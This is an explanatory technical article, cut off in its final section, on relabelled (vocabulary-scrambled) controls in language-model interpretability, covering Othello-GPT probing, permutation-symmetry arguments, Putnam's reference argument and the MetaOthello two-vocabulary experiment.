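# Vocabulary-scrambled isomorphic controls in language-model interpretability

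## What a relabelled control is and what it is for

A relabelled control, or vocabulary-scrambled isomorphic control, is a second version of a task in which the tokens swap names one for one but the rules stay the same. The two versions are isomorphic, meaning identical in structure, because renaming the tokens turns one exactly into the other. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, use these controls to test whether a structure they have found in a model depends on the task itself or on the particular tokens used to present it. The literature has no settled name for the practice, and the experiments use tasks as different as board games, small programming languages, ciphers and planning problems.

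Tokens are the units that a language model reads and writes. In ordinary text they are words or pieces of words; in a toy setting they can be moves in a game. The model is trained by next-token prediction, in which it assigns a probability to every token that might come next and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that did. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. At each position in the sequence, a transformer keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The vectors that the model computes as it processes the sequence are its activations.

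A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those activations. A linear probe takes only weighted sums of the activations, while a multi-layer probe adds a nonlinear step and can therefore do more computing of its own. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use interventions, in which they alter the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted.

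### Othello-GPT

The standard example is a small transformer that learned Othello from move lists. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer model on 20 million random legal games, using 60 tokens, one for each square except the four filled at the start. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memory of past games cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5 still erred only 0.02% of the time.

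Interpretability researchers call the board a latent state because it underlies the token sequence but is not stated in it. Li and colleagues trained probes to recover each square as black, white or empty. A two-layer probe got 1.7% of squares wrong at its best layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network got about a quarter wrong. Linear probes always got at least 20% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced this failure to how the colours were coded. Labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to 99.6%.

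Both groups then edited the model's activations to change the probe's reading of one disc, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position, counting both wrong and missing moves. Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.12 by adjusting the activations step by step, and Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 by adding a single vector at each layer.

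The original finding dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns one small architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models from several families. They reported up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, which matches learned features without labelled pairs, and found that the different models' board features were highly similar. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. The similarity does not show what the models have in common, however, because all of them learned from the same kind of move lists.

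### What a successful probe leaves open

One doubt is that the model may hold only token statistics, a long list of correlations between moves that happens to line up with the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that counts of which words occur together give a rough linear picture of relations such as that between a country and its capital. A probe that finds such a relation in a network's activations may therefore have found something that was already in the data.

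In Othello, a list of the tokens played so far is enough to tell empty squares from full ones, because each token names a square and an occupied square never becomes empty again. The linear probe of Nanda and colleagues made this distinction with 98.9% accuracy after only the first layer's attention heads, the components that copy information between positions. The colours are harder to determine because they depend on the order of the moves and on every capture. The interventions also suggest that the model has more than a list of correlations, particularly those in which Li and colleagues set up boards that no legal game can reach and still got matching predictions. But they don't show how much the internal board depends on the particular tokens in which the model learned it.

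The other doubt is that the probe, which learns from correct answers, may have learned to compute the board itself from a record of the moves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses nothing of the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task on top of it. Transformer language models meet this condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that these models map different inputs to different activations, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models.

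A lossless record can still be hard to read. Probes do poorly on untrained networks, which suggests that a two-layer probe cannot replay a game of Othello from just any encoding of the moves. But a trained network might keep a record of the moves that is easier to read, in which case the comparison with an untrained network proves less than it seems to. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) responds to the same worry by reporting each probe's score against that of a control probe with altered labels, because a probe could do well merely by recognising where in a chain of reasoning a state comes from.

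### Renaming an opening

An Othello game might open D6, C6, C5, with Black moving first and White's two starting discs on D5 and E4. Relabelling gives all sixty tokens new names, one for one, so F1 could stand for the square D6, A7 for C6 and G2 for C5.

| Turn | Square played | Disc that changes colour | Original token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | D6 | D5, white to black | D6 | F1 |
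| 2, White | C6 | D5, black to white | C6 | A7 |
| 3, Black | C5 | D5, white to black | C5 | G2 |

In ordinary Othello, the sequence F1, A7, G2 is illegal because a disc on F1 would not touch any other disc. Under the new names, it is the same opening, with the same captures and the same resulting board. The square F1 also has a new token, and every token keeps its new meaning in every game.

Write π for the renaming and m₁, m₂, … for the moves. Then for every legal game

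P′(π(mₜ₊₁) | π(m₁), …, π(mₜ)) = P(mₜ₊₁ | m₁, …, mₜ),

where P gives the probabilities of next moves in the original data and P′ those in the relabelled data. The distributional structure, the pattern of which tokens follow which, comes through whole. Lexical associations, meaning whatever a model has already learned about a particular token, do not. A fresh Othello network has none to lose: it starts with random vectors for its sixty tokens, and nothing in the name D6 hints that C6 lies next to it. A model that has read much of the internet has a great many.

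### Three designs

Researchers have built experiments on this idea in three ways. The most literal is to train a model on a relabelled copy. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) did this with a variant of Othello called Iago. A "syntax map" assigns each token, a number from 0 to 63, to one square on the board. Iago has the same rules as Othello but a different syntax map. After training, one can compare the internal board representations learned under the two maps. This addresses the doubt about token statistics at least partly. A structure that reappears under the new labels cannot depend on which token stood for which square, but it may still depend on which tokens tend to follow which, because relabelling preserves those patterns along with the rules.

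A researcher can also leave the model and its input unchanged and change the meanings that the probe is trained to read. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grids before and after each program but not the steps between, which they trained a probe to recover. They then swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", recomputed the robot's routes, and trained a new probe to read the new routes from the original activations.

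Jin and Rinard used this control to test whether the probe, rather than the model, was doing the interpreting. If the activations hold only what they call a syntactic record, a list of the inputs and the commands so far, a new probe should learn the exchanged meanings about as well as the original ones. If it does clearly worse, the activations must be better suited to the original meanings in some way. Random labels could not replace this control, because they also destroy the way commands combine into programs.

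Controls for pretrained models, which have already learned from a large body of text, usually present a familiar task under new names. The "ICL" in *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) stands for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. The paper replaces words using a fixed one-to-one scheme, so that "school", for instance, becomes "apple" in every example and in the test question. Because the scheme is reversible, the model could in principle learn it from enough examples. This design also addresses the doubt about token statistics. For a pretrained model, the doubt is that a correct answer may depend mostly on what the model learned about the word "school" during pretraining, and little on the examples in the prompt.

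A pretrained model might also translate the relabelled input back and answer from memory, which would defeat the purpose of the control. *Rashid* (2026) uses a reversible letter substitution to turn well-known languages into apparently new ones, and it tests whether language models can undo the substitution. The tested models could not, even with step-by-step instructions, but a stronger model would need its own check.

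### Shuffled words and scrambled letters

Shuffling a text looks similar to relabelling it, but shuffling keeps the tokens and destroys the rules that govern their order. The three moves of the opening above can be arranged in six orders, of which only two are legal games: the original, and C5, C6, D6, which ends on the same board. C6 cannot come first, since the only legal first moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4. A model may therefore fail on shuffled games only because the moves no longer follow the rules. That cannot explain a failure on relabelled games, which are exactly as regular as the originals.

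Scrambling the letters inside words comes closer to relabelling, but it is not one-to-one because it can merge different words. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) put the inner letters of each English word into alphabetical order, which turns "form" and "from" into the same string. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, such mergers affected only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct words, and the language model BERT could choose the right original from its context in 96.58% of cases. Sorting all the letters, including the first and last, merged 13,904 words.

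Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small models from scratch, one on clean text and one on each kind of scrambled text, and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The model trained on text with only the inner letters of each word sorted at first averaged 0.675, against 0.712 for the clean-text model, but reached 0.709 after four times as much training. The model trained on text with all letters sorted stayed at 0.694 however long it trained. Sperduti and Moreo interpret this as evidence that sorting all the letters removes information, whereas the milder scrambling mostly hides it.

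How a model splits text into tokens also matters. If "person" is a single token, then "peorsn" is an arbitrary new token to the model, and the scrambling in effect relabels that word. But scrambling may also change how a word is split. For example, "trust" was one token in the clean text, while its scrambled form "trsut" became two. Ciphers like the one in *Rashid* may have the same problem, because they map letters one for one but not necessarily tokens.

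### What "semantics" means in these studies

The word "semantics" has at least four meanings in this literature. In the Othello work, it means the latent state, which is the arrangement of discs at a given moment. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg limit their definition of a world model to this sense, so a network has to represent the current state but need not be able to simulate how an action would change it.

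Jin and Rinard use a more exact notion, the formal meaning of a program. A trace is the series of states a program passes through on a given input, and the program's meaning is the collection of all its traces. The robot's position after the third command is a latent state much like an Othello board, but the meaning of "turn left" is the rule that carries any state into the next one, and Jin and Rinard exchange that rule.

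With pretrained models, the word usually refers to what a model has learned about words from the contexts they appear in. This is the distributional view of meaning, which Sperduti and Moreo trace to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. Replacing "school" with "apple" removes the associations of "school" and adds those of "apple", so a renamed task can be misleading as well as unfamiliar.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on the form of language alone cannot supply meaning, and the work on both Othello-GPT and the robot programs was partly a reply to them. A relabelled control, however, reveals little about reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it stands for. Renaming D6 as F1 changes nothing on any real board, and if the original tokens failed to refer to anything, the new ones fail in the same way.

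## What relabelling changes and what it leaves the same

Formally, a relabelling is a bijection π, or one-to-one mapping, on the vocabulary V, the set of all a model's tokens. It turns a sequence x = x₁x₂…xₙ into π(x) = π(x₁)π(x₂)…π(xₙ). If P gives the probability of a sequence in the original language and P′ its probability in the relabelled one, then

P′(π(x)) = P(x), or equivalently P′(y) = P(π⁻¹(y)).

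A relabelled sequence y has the same probability as the original sequence obtained by undoing the renaming. The earlier formula for next moves follows, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two sequence probabilities and the renaming changes neither.

The new names can come from the same vocabulary or from a separate one. Chawla and colleagues define the syntax maps for Othello and Iago on the same 64 token numbers. If φ₁ is the Othello map from tokens to squares and φ₂ is the Iago map, then the relabelling is π = φ₂⁻¹ ∘ φ₁, which takes each token to its Othello square and then takes that square to its Iago token. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) instead gives every token a duplicate, which produces "cloned languages" with no token in common. When one model has to learn both versions, separate vocabularies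 let it identify the version from any single token. In a shared vocabulary, a token stands for different things in the two versions, and the model can only tell from context which one applies.

### A language of four words

A toy language has the words "dog", "cat", "barks" and "sleeps". Each text starts with a noun, and nouns and verbs then alternate. Both nouns are equally likely at the start and after either verb. "Dog" is followed by "barks" three times out of four and otherwise by "sleeps", while "cat" is always followed by "sleeps". The relabelling renames "dog" as "sleeps", "cat" as "dog", "barks" as "cat" and "sleeps" as "barks". The table gives the probability of each next word and, in brackets, the pair's count in a corpus of 1,600 neighbouring pairs. Each label shows the original word followed by its new name.

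| Current word | Next: dog → sleeps | Next: cat → dog | Next: barks → cat | Next: sleeps → barks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → sleeps | 0 | 0 | 0.75 (300) | 0.25 (100) |
| cat → dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (400) |
| barks → cat | 0.5 (150) | 0.5 (150) | 0 | 0 |
| sleeps → barks | 0.5 (250) | 0.5 (250) | 0 | 0 |

Relabelling does not change the counts or probabilities of corresponding strings. "Dog barks" occurs 300 times in the original corpus, and its counterpart, "sleeps cat", occurs 300 times in the relabelled one. In both pairs, the second word follows the first with a probability of 0.75. The text "dog barks cat sleeps" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1875 in the original language. Its counterpart, "sleeps cat dog barks", has the same probability in the relabelled language, although it is impossible in the original. Even a perfect predictor faces about 0.70 bits of uncertainty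 per word in both languages.

Relabelling also preserves the word classes. "Barks" and "sleeps" have identical rows of probabilities, so a model could group them without any information about what barking means, and it would find the same group under the new names. Finding the group in both versions therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned something about verbs or only about their probabilities. A relabelled control cannot separate semantics from token statistics in general.

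Those statistics can contain much that looks like meaning. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) describe each token by its "probability signatures". The zeroth-order signature is the distribution of correct answers given that the token appears in the input, which is similar to a row in the table. Higher-order signatures add the joint distribution of one, two or more of the surrounding tokens. In signatures computed from real text, they found structured relations among numbers, a cycle of weekdays and clusters of related nouns. If the names of the weekdays were swapped with those of seven vegetables throughout such a corpus, the vegetable names would form the same cycle.

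In the relabelled toy language, "barks" always follows "dog", because "dog" now stands for the cat and "barks" for sleeping. A pretrained model that relied on its English associations would therefore get this right without having learned the toy language's rules. A random renaming can easily produce such coincidences in a small vocabulary, which is a reason to test several. Renaming also doesn't preserve tasks that depend on spelling. If the task is to put words in alphabetical order, renaming them changes the answers, so the new version is no longer isomorphic to the old.

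### Why separately trained models should match

If a researcher trains one network on the original four-word corpus and another, from scratch, on the relabelled one, the two are certain to predict equally well, apart from differences due to random initialisation.

A transformer uses an embedding matrix E to read tokens and an unembedding matrix U to score possible next tokens. Each matrix has one row of numbers per token. θ denotes all the other weights. πE is E with the row of each token w moved to the position of π(w), and πU is defined likewise. The argument has five steps.

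1. Moving the rows cancels the renaming. On the input π(x), a model with weights πE, πU and θ picks up exactly the vectors that a model with E, U and θ picks up on x. Everything in between is the same computation, and the score for π(w) equals the original score for w.
2. The loss, the prediction error that training reduces, is therefore equal too, if one compares the moved rows on the relabelled corpus with the original rows on the original corpus.
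3. So are the gradients, which tell the optimiser how to adjust each weight. The row of π(w) in one run gets the gradient that the row of w gets in the other, and θ gets the same gradient in both.
4. An optimiser that treats all rows alike preserves this match at every update, provided the two runs process corresponding batches in the same order.
5. Before training, the rows are independent random draws from one distribution, so πE and πU are exactly as likely a starting point as E and U.

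Training on the relabelled corpus thus yields the same distribution of models as training on the original, except that the rows are permuted. In the toy language, the vector one run learns for "dog" is the vector the other run learns for "sleeps".

The published proofs cover simpler networks than transformers. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, call a learning algorithm equivariant if applying the same transformation to the training and test inputs leaves the distribution of its outputs unchanged. They proved this property for two-layer networks learning modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number p as hours do on a clock, and concluded that every permuted version of the task is exactly as hard as the original. When the network has to output the sum, the symmetry covers permuted answers as well as inputs. *On the non-universality of deep learning*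 (2022) contains the corresponding result for fully connected networks. The five steps above extend the reasoning to transformers by inference, which requires only that tokens have no way into or out of the network except through their rows.

Step 4 holds for Adam, the optimiser used to train many language models, even though Adam rescales each weight separately according to that weight's gradient history. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that Adam is equivariant under permutations but not under rotations, whereas plain stochastic gradient descent is equivariant under both. Permutation equivariance is enough here because relabelling only permutes rows.

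A network with this symmetry also gains nothing from well-chosen names. Numbering the elements of modular addition from 0 to p − 1 is one of many arbitrary labellings. Early in training, a network behaves roughly like a kernel method, which compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. Mohamadi and colleagues used the fact that the labels are arbitrary to prove that, in this phase, the network cannot reach a low squared error on modular addition unless its training data include a constant fraction of all p² possible sums. Networks generalise from a smaller fraction only after they leave this phase.

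We should therefore expect equal scores from separately trained models, whatever they have learned. The single-game models of Chawla and colleagues scored 0.995 on Othello and 0.994 on Iago, where 1 is perfect, but this agreement has no bearing on meaning. A large gap would more likely be due to a bug or an unlucky random start. We should not expect the two networks to have identical activations, since activations differ even between two runs on the same corpus with different random starts. Two such runs are the right baseline for any comparison of the networks' internals.

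### One model for both versions

A single network trained on both versions might develop a separate mechanism for each vocabulary or use one mechanism for both. Either could predict well, and symmetry does not determine which the network learns. Sharing is far from automatic. Schäfer and colleagues found that a model trained on equal shares of two English copies predicted worse than one trained on the same amount of text in a single copy.

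Even in this design, equal scores on the two versions mean little. If the vocabularies are separate and each supplies half the data, exchanging every token with its duplicate does not change the distribution of the mixed corpus. By the five steps above, average performance on the two versions must then be equal. Symmetry does not settle whether corresponding sequences produce corresponding activations, whether an edit designed for one version works on the other, or whether training on one improves performance on the other, so these measurements are more informative.

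*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) went further by reassigning the tokens in every sequence. Its transformers learned arithmetic in algebraic groups, sets whose elements combine by a rule resembling addition. Because a token could stand for a different element in each sequence, its vector could not store a fixed meaning. The models still reached near-perfect accuracy and generalised to groups absent from training. The mechanisms Todd and colleagues isolated include an attention head that copies answers using the fact that the order of the operands does not matter, and a way of recognising the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged. Both depend on how tokens relate within a sequence.

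For a pretrained model, the symmetry argument fails at step 5. Earlier training has changed each row differently, so the rows are no longer interchangeable. If the model does worse under new names, the drop is some measure of how much it relied on the old ones. Unless the model has translated the new names back into the old ones, equal performance is also informative, because no symmetry guarantees it.

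### Matching lookup tables

Even if the vectors for the two versions match perfectly after a rotation, the model may not have an abstract grasp of the task. The toy language provides a hypothetical counterexample, a model that stores only each word's row of next-word probabilities. With the coordinates in the order "dog", "cat", "barks", "sleeps", the vector for "dog" in the original language is (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25). Its counterpart in the relabelled language is "sleeps", with the vector (0, 0.75, 0.25, 0). The second vector has the same four numbers in a different order, and the same reordering turns every other original vector into its counterpart.

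Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another. Any reordering of coordinates is such a rotation or reflection, so the fit here would be perfect, even though the model contains only two lookup tables.

A table could handle Othello, where the legal moves depend on the whole game, if it had a row for every possible sequence of moves instead of being indexed by the last word. It would be absurdly large, but its two versions would still match. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise a similar case when they define a world model: a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

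Real training can also produce geometry of this kind. Yao and colleagues found that in networks that start with small weights, token vectors first come to resemble the zeroth-order signatures and only later those that include more context. In an addition task, the number vectors first formed a smooth line and later split into odd and even. They attribute the delay to the higher-order terms multiplying together more of the embedding weights, which start out tiny. Matching token vectors are therefore weak evidence for anything beyond statistics.

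Evidence of a latent state has to come from probes and interventions. In an Othello position with one empty square left and a legal move there, the correct prediction puts all the probability on that square, whatever the colours of the other 63 discs. A probe could not read those colours from a model whose activations held only next-move probabilities. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function of the network's output could recover it. They call it "learned" if no simple function of the input could recover it, and "causal" if it helps determine the output. The matched tables fail the test of emergence because they contain only output.

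Interventions provide stronger evidence against the full table of move sequences as an explanation. The table has no row for a board that no legal game can reach, so it doesn't explain why edits to Othello-GPT still produced suitable moves on such boards. A relabelled control can then also show that the model uses the same latent state for both vocabularies.

### Form, meaning and reference

A model that passes all these tests might still use words that fail to refer to anything. A philosophical argument in Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which also uses permutations, shows why structure cannot settle whether they refer. The argument keeps the words fixed and permutes the things they stand for. An interpretation of a language assigns an object to each name and a set of objects, or of pairs of objects, to each predicate. Given any permutation h of the objects, we can reinterpret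 the language so that a name for a becomes a name for h(a), and a predicate that applied to a and b applies to h(a) and h(b) instead.

A simple sentence such as "a is on b" is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old, because h applies to both the objects and the relation. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, since h leaves no object out. Putnam then reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet the sentence is true in exactly the same possible circumstances as before. He concluded that fixing the truth of whole sentences does not fix what their words refer to.

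This problem arises in Othello. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps D6 with F4, keeps the starting position and its colours the same, and turns every legal game into another legal game. If a generator picks each move at random from the legal ones, a game and its reflection are equally probable, so no number of these games could determine whether the token D6 stands for the square D6 or for F4. A half-turn of the board adds E3 as a candidate, and a reflection across the other diagonal adds C5. Probes still recover the "right" square because researchers supply the labels that settle the choice. The symmetries also matter when choosing a relabelling, because one that coincided with a symmetry would leave the distribution of games unchanged and test nothing.

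Critics replied to Putnam that causal contact fixes reference. On their view, "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, prompt people to use the word. Putnam answered that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted too. David Lewis objected in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that the causal theory requires the causal relation itself to hold, not just that sentences about causation be true. He also suggested that some classes of things, including cats, are by nature better candidates for reference than arbitrary collections. On either account, reference depends on more than which sentences are true.

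*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) raises a related problem about language models. Bender and Koller define form as the observable marks of language, such as text, and meaning as the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the statistical patterns in the messages of two stranded English speakers. It learns to imitate one of them well enough for small talk. But when the other faces a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected any word with a stick or a bear.

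Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another. If they are right, a relabelled corpus keeps most of what matters for meaning, and a model trained on it from scratch could acquire the same conceptual roles under different names. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen gave a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, using one of Putnam's own examples. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community of speakers in which it did. A model trained on the writing of such speakers might inherit reference in the same way.

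A relabelled control cannot show which of these positions is correct, because the conceptual roles are the same in both versions and the token distribution does not include the history that might connect a word to elms.

### Symbols that never occurred in training

Whether a model can apply a rule to new names is an easier question, and there is some theory on it. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies "template tasks", in which the answer depends on the pattern of symbols and not on which symbols appear. In the simplest one, a network learns to output +1 for pairs such as AA and BB and −1 for pairs such as AB and BA. The test pairs, such as CC and CD, use symbols that were absent from training.

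Fully connected networks fail this test, and the proof uses the symmetry described above. Reshuffling the inputs that encode C and D does not change training data that contain neither symbol. The trained network's average output over random initialisations must therefore be the same for CC and CD, although the correct answers differ. Neither more training data nor switching to Adam helps.

Transformers have an advantage because attention compares the tokens at different positions with one another. The network can use the fact that two positions hold the same token, whichever token it is, and renaming never changes that fact. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer generalises to unseen symbols on template tasks with numerical answers, given enough varied data. The error is at most

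C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

except with a small probability governed by δ and n. C is a constant for the task, n is the number of training examples and ρ measures diversity, which is high when no single token fills the placeholders often. The proof trains only the final layer and leaves all the others at their random starting values, so it shows what the architecture makes possible more than how ordinary training proceeds.

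The outcome changes when the answer is an unseen symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, when the task is to copy a single token, early training stops reducing the loss on unseen tokens as the embedding dimension grows. Adding one trainable number to each attention head removed this failure by making it easier to pass a token's vector straight through.

With several new symbols, a further problem appears. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that the unembeddings of unseen tokens collapse during training until they are nearly the same vector. An unseen token is never the right answer, so training lowers the scores of all such tokens in much the same way, while weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks whatever differences remain. For plain gradient descent, they proved that each step multiplies the distance between two unseen tokens' unembeddings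 by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, η the learning rate, r a bound on the length of the final activations and p the highest probability that the model gives to either token on any training example. Once the model fits its data well, p approaches zero and the factor falls below 1.

The next experiment used ten-layer transformers trained to solve logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", with 100 symbols held back for testing. Standard models failed when even one symbol was new. Models with a copying component, trained on 9,600 different symbols, could handle a new symbol in the question but not a puzzle in which every symbol was new. They could solve those puzzles too when their token vectors were frozen at their random starting values. A model that fails on unfamiliar names may therefore have learned the rule but be unable to tell the new names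 apart.

### Where exact equivalence fails

Pretrained models also have this problem. Gemma 3, a family of open-weight language models from Google, has 99 unused tokens that its developers reserved for later purposes. These are not ideal neutral names, because their embeddings are more alike than those of ordinary tokens. Lazić and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, with one billion parameters, the unused tokens averaged 0.78, compared with 0.09 for a random sample of ordinary tokens. In the largest, with 27 billion, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01.

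They also fine-tuned the smallest model on logic puzzles, using English adjectives, letters or the unused tokens as symbols. With adjectives or letters, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps. With the unused tokens, it took about 5,000. The puzzles had the same structure, so the difference came from the symbols. Training with letters was the most stable, which Lazić and colleagues tentatively attributed to letters often being used as variable names. A relabelled task can therefore be harder for a pretrained model even if it has no misleading associations to overcome.

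Tokenisation can also break the equivalence if a single-token word gets a replacement that splits into two tokens, as can happen with scrambled letters. The sequence then gets longer, every later word shifts position, and predicting the replacement takes two steps instead of one, so scores per token are no longer comparable. Lazić and colleagues checked that each of their symbols was a single token. Schäfer and colleagues avoided the issue by duplicating the vocabulary after tokenising the text.

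Word frequency is not a confound when a model trains from scratch on one fully relabelled corpus, because each new name appears as often as the one it replaced. But if a prompt to a pretrained model replaces a common word with a rare one, the new name appeared less often in the model's training data, and any drop in performance reflects both that difference and the loss of the old associations.

When one model trains on both copies, the researcher decides how often each occurs. Schäfer and colleagues randomly assigned each sequence to one copy, which makes corresponding sequences equally probable within their copies but does not give them equal counts in a finite corpus. They also varied the overall ratio between the copies, and this alone changed how closely the two sets of representations aligned.

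## One model trained on Othello under two token assignments

A single network trained on both Othello and a relabelled copy could develop one mechanism or two, and the symmetry between the games does not determine which. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues trained a transformer on equal numbers of ordinary games and relabelled games, which they call Iago. They found where the network's activations represent the board in each game and measured how closely a rotation could match the two representations. They then applied a rotation partway through the computation to see whether the network's predictions would switch from one set of token meanings to the other.

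### The games and the networks

MetaOthello is a suite of four games on the same eight-by-eight board. The games are ordinary Othello (called Classic), Iago, and two others that use the Classic tokens but have different rules.

| Game | Token meanings | What happens to trapped discs | Which moves are legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | standard | all change colour | those that trap a disc |
| Iago | scrambled | as in Classic | as in Classic |
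| NoMidFlip | standard | only the two ends of a trapped line change colour | as in Classic |
| DelFlank | standard | all leave the board | depends on the neighbouring squares |

NoMidFlip differs from Classic only when a move traps three or more discs in one line, because a shorter line has no middle. DelFlank differs from Classic from the start because it also begins with a more spread-out arrangement of discs.

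Chawla and colleagues generated 20 million complete games of each kind, picking every move at random from the legal ones. They trained one network on each kind and three more on mixtures that paired Classic with each of the others. All seven networks have eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Each network trained on its full dataset 250 times in batches of 4,096 games, or about 1.2 million updates for a single-game network and 2.4 million for a mixed one. The mixed networks trained on twice as many games, so they had the same exposure to each kind as the single-game networks.

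The paper describes the Classic and Iago vocabularies as disjoint, but it lists only 66 tokens: one for each of the 64 squares, one for a passed turn and one for padding. Two disjoint vocabularies would need at least 120 tokens for the moves alone. The notes Chawla and colleagues published with their models also give a vocabulary size of 66 for every network, including the Classic–Iago one, and their training-data notes describe Iago as a fixed permutation from squares to tokens. The two games therefore almost certainly use the same tokens with permuted meanings, unlike the artificial languages of mOthello, which have their own tokens.

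With shared tokens, the network has to identify the game from context, but the first move will usually be enough. Each game has four legal opening moves, and if the permutation is random, there is a 77% chance that the two sets of opening tokens do not overlap. In that case, the first token always identifies the game, and every later position can attend to it.

### The α score

Raw prediction error is hard to compare across positions because some positions are less predictable than others. An average loss of 2 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, is nearly perfect when seven moves are legal, since even a perfect predictor would lose ln 7 ≈ 1.95. When only one move is legal, a perfect predictor loses nothing and 2 nats is a poor result. Chawla and colleagues therefore measured performance with a score they call α:

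α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U).

P is the true distribution of the next move, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives all 66 tokens the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

which measures the extra loss from predicting with Q when P is the truth. A score of 1 means that the prediction matches the true distribution exactly, and 0 means that it is no better than a uniform guess. The score falls below 0 when the network confidently predicts the wrong moves.

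Suppose four moves are legal, so each has a true probability of 0.25. The uniform guess has a divergence of ln(66/4) ≈ 2.80. A network that gives each legal move 0.24 has a divergence of ln(0.25/0.24) ≈ 0.04 and scores α ≈ 0.985. If it gives each only 0.001, the divergence rises to about 5.52 and α drops to −0.97. α has no lower limit, because the divergence grows without bound as the probability the network gives a legal move approaches zero.

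For a mixed network, P also has to account for uncertainty about which game is being played. The likelihood of a sequence under each game is the product of 1/(number of legal moves) over all the turns so far, or zero if any move was illegal in that game. Bayes' rule converts these likelihoods into a probability for each game, and P is the average of the two games' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The weighting hardly matters for Classic and Iago, which can usually be distinguished by their opening moves, but it matters a lot for Classic and NoMidFlip, whose games can look alike for many moves.

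The mixed network learned both games almost as well as separately trained networks of the same size. It scored 0.992 on Classic and 0.991 on Iago, compared with 0.995 and 0.994 for the separate networks. In a position with ten legal moves, a score of 0.992 means the typical legal move gets about 98.5% of the probability it should have.

The two mixed scores are close, again because of symmetry. Applying the inverse of the Iago permutation to every token in the mixture turns the Iago games into Classic games, and the Classic games into Iago games made with the inverse permutation. A random permutation is as likely as its inverse, so neither version has an advantage on average.

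### Two boards at right angles

Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes to find the two games' boards at each of the mixed network's eight layers, using 100,000 games with a fifth held out for validation. A probe consists of 64 small classifiers, one per square, which label the square as empty, holding a disc of the player to move, or holding an opposing disc. Each label has its own direction in the 512-dimensional activation space, and a larger component of the activations along that direction counts in favour of the label. Each probe therefore has 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

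Each direction in Classic, such as the one for "D6 is empty", has a counterpart in Iago. The average cosine similarity between these pairs was about 0.03, an angle of about 88 degrees. The network thus stores the same board in almost perpendicular directions depending on which tokens the moves came in, so a Classic probe should be nearly useless for reading an Iago board.

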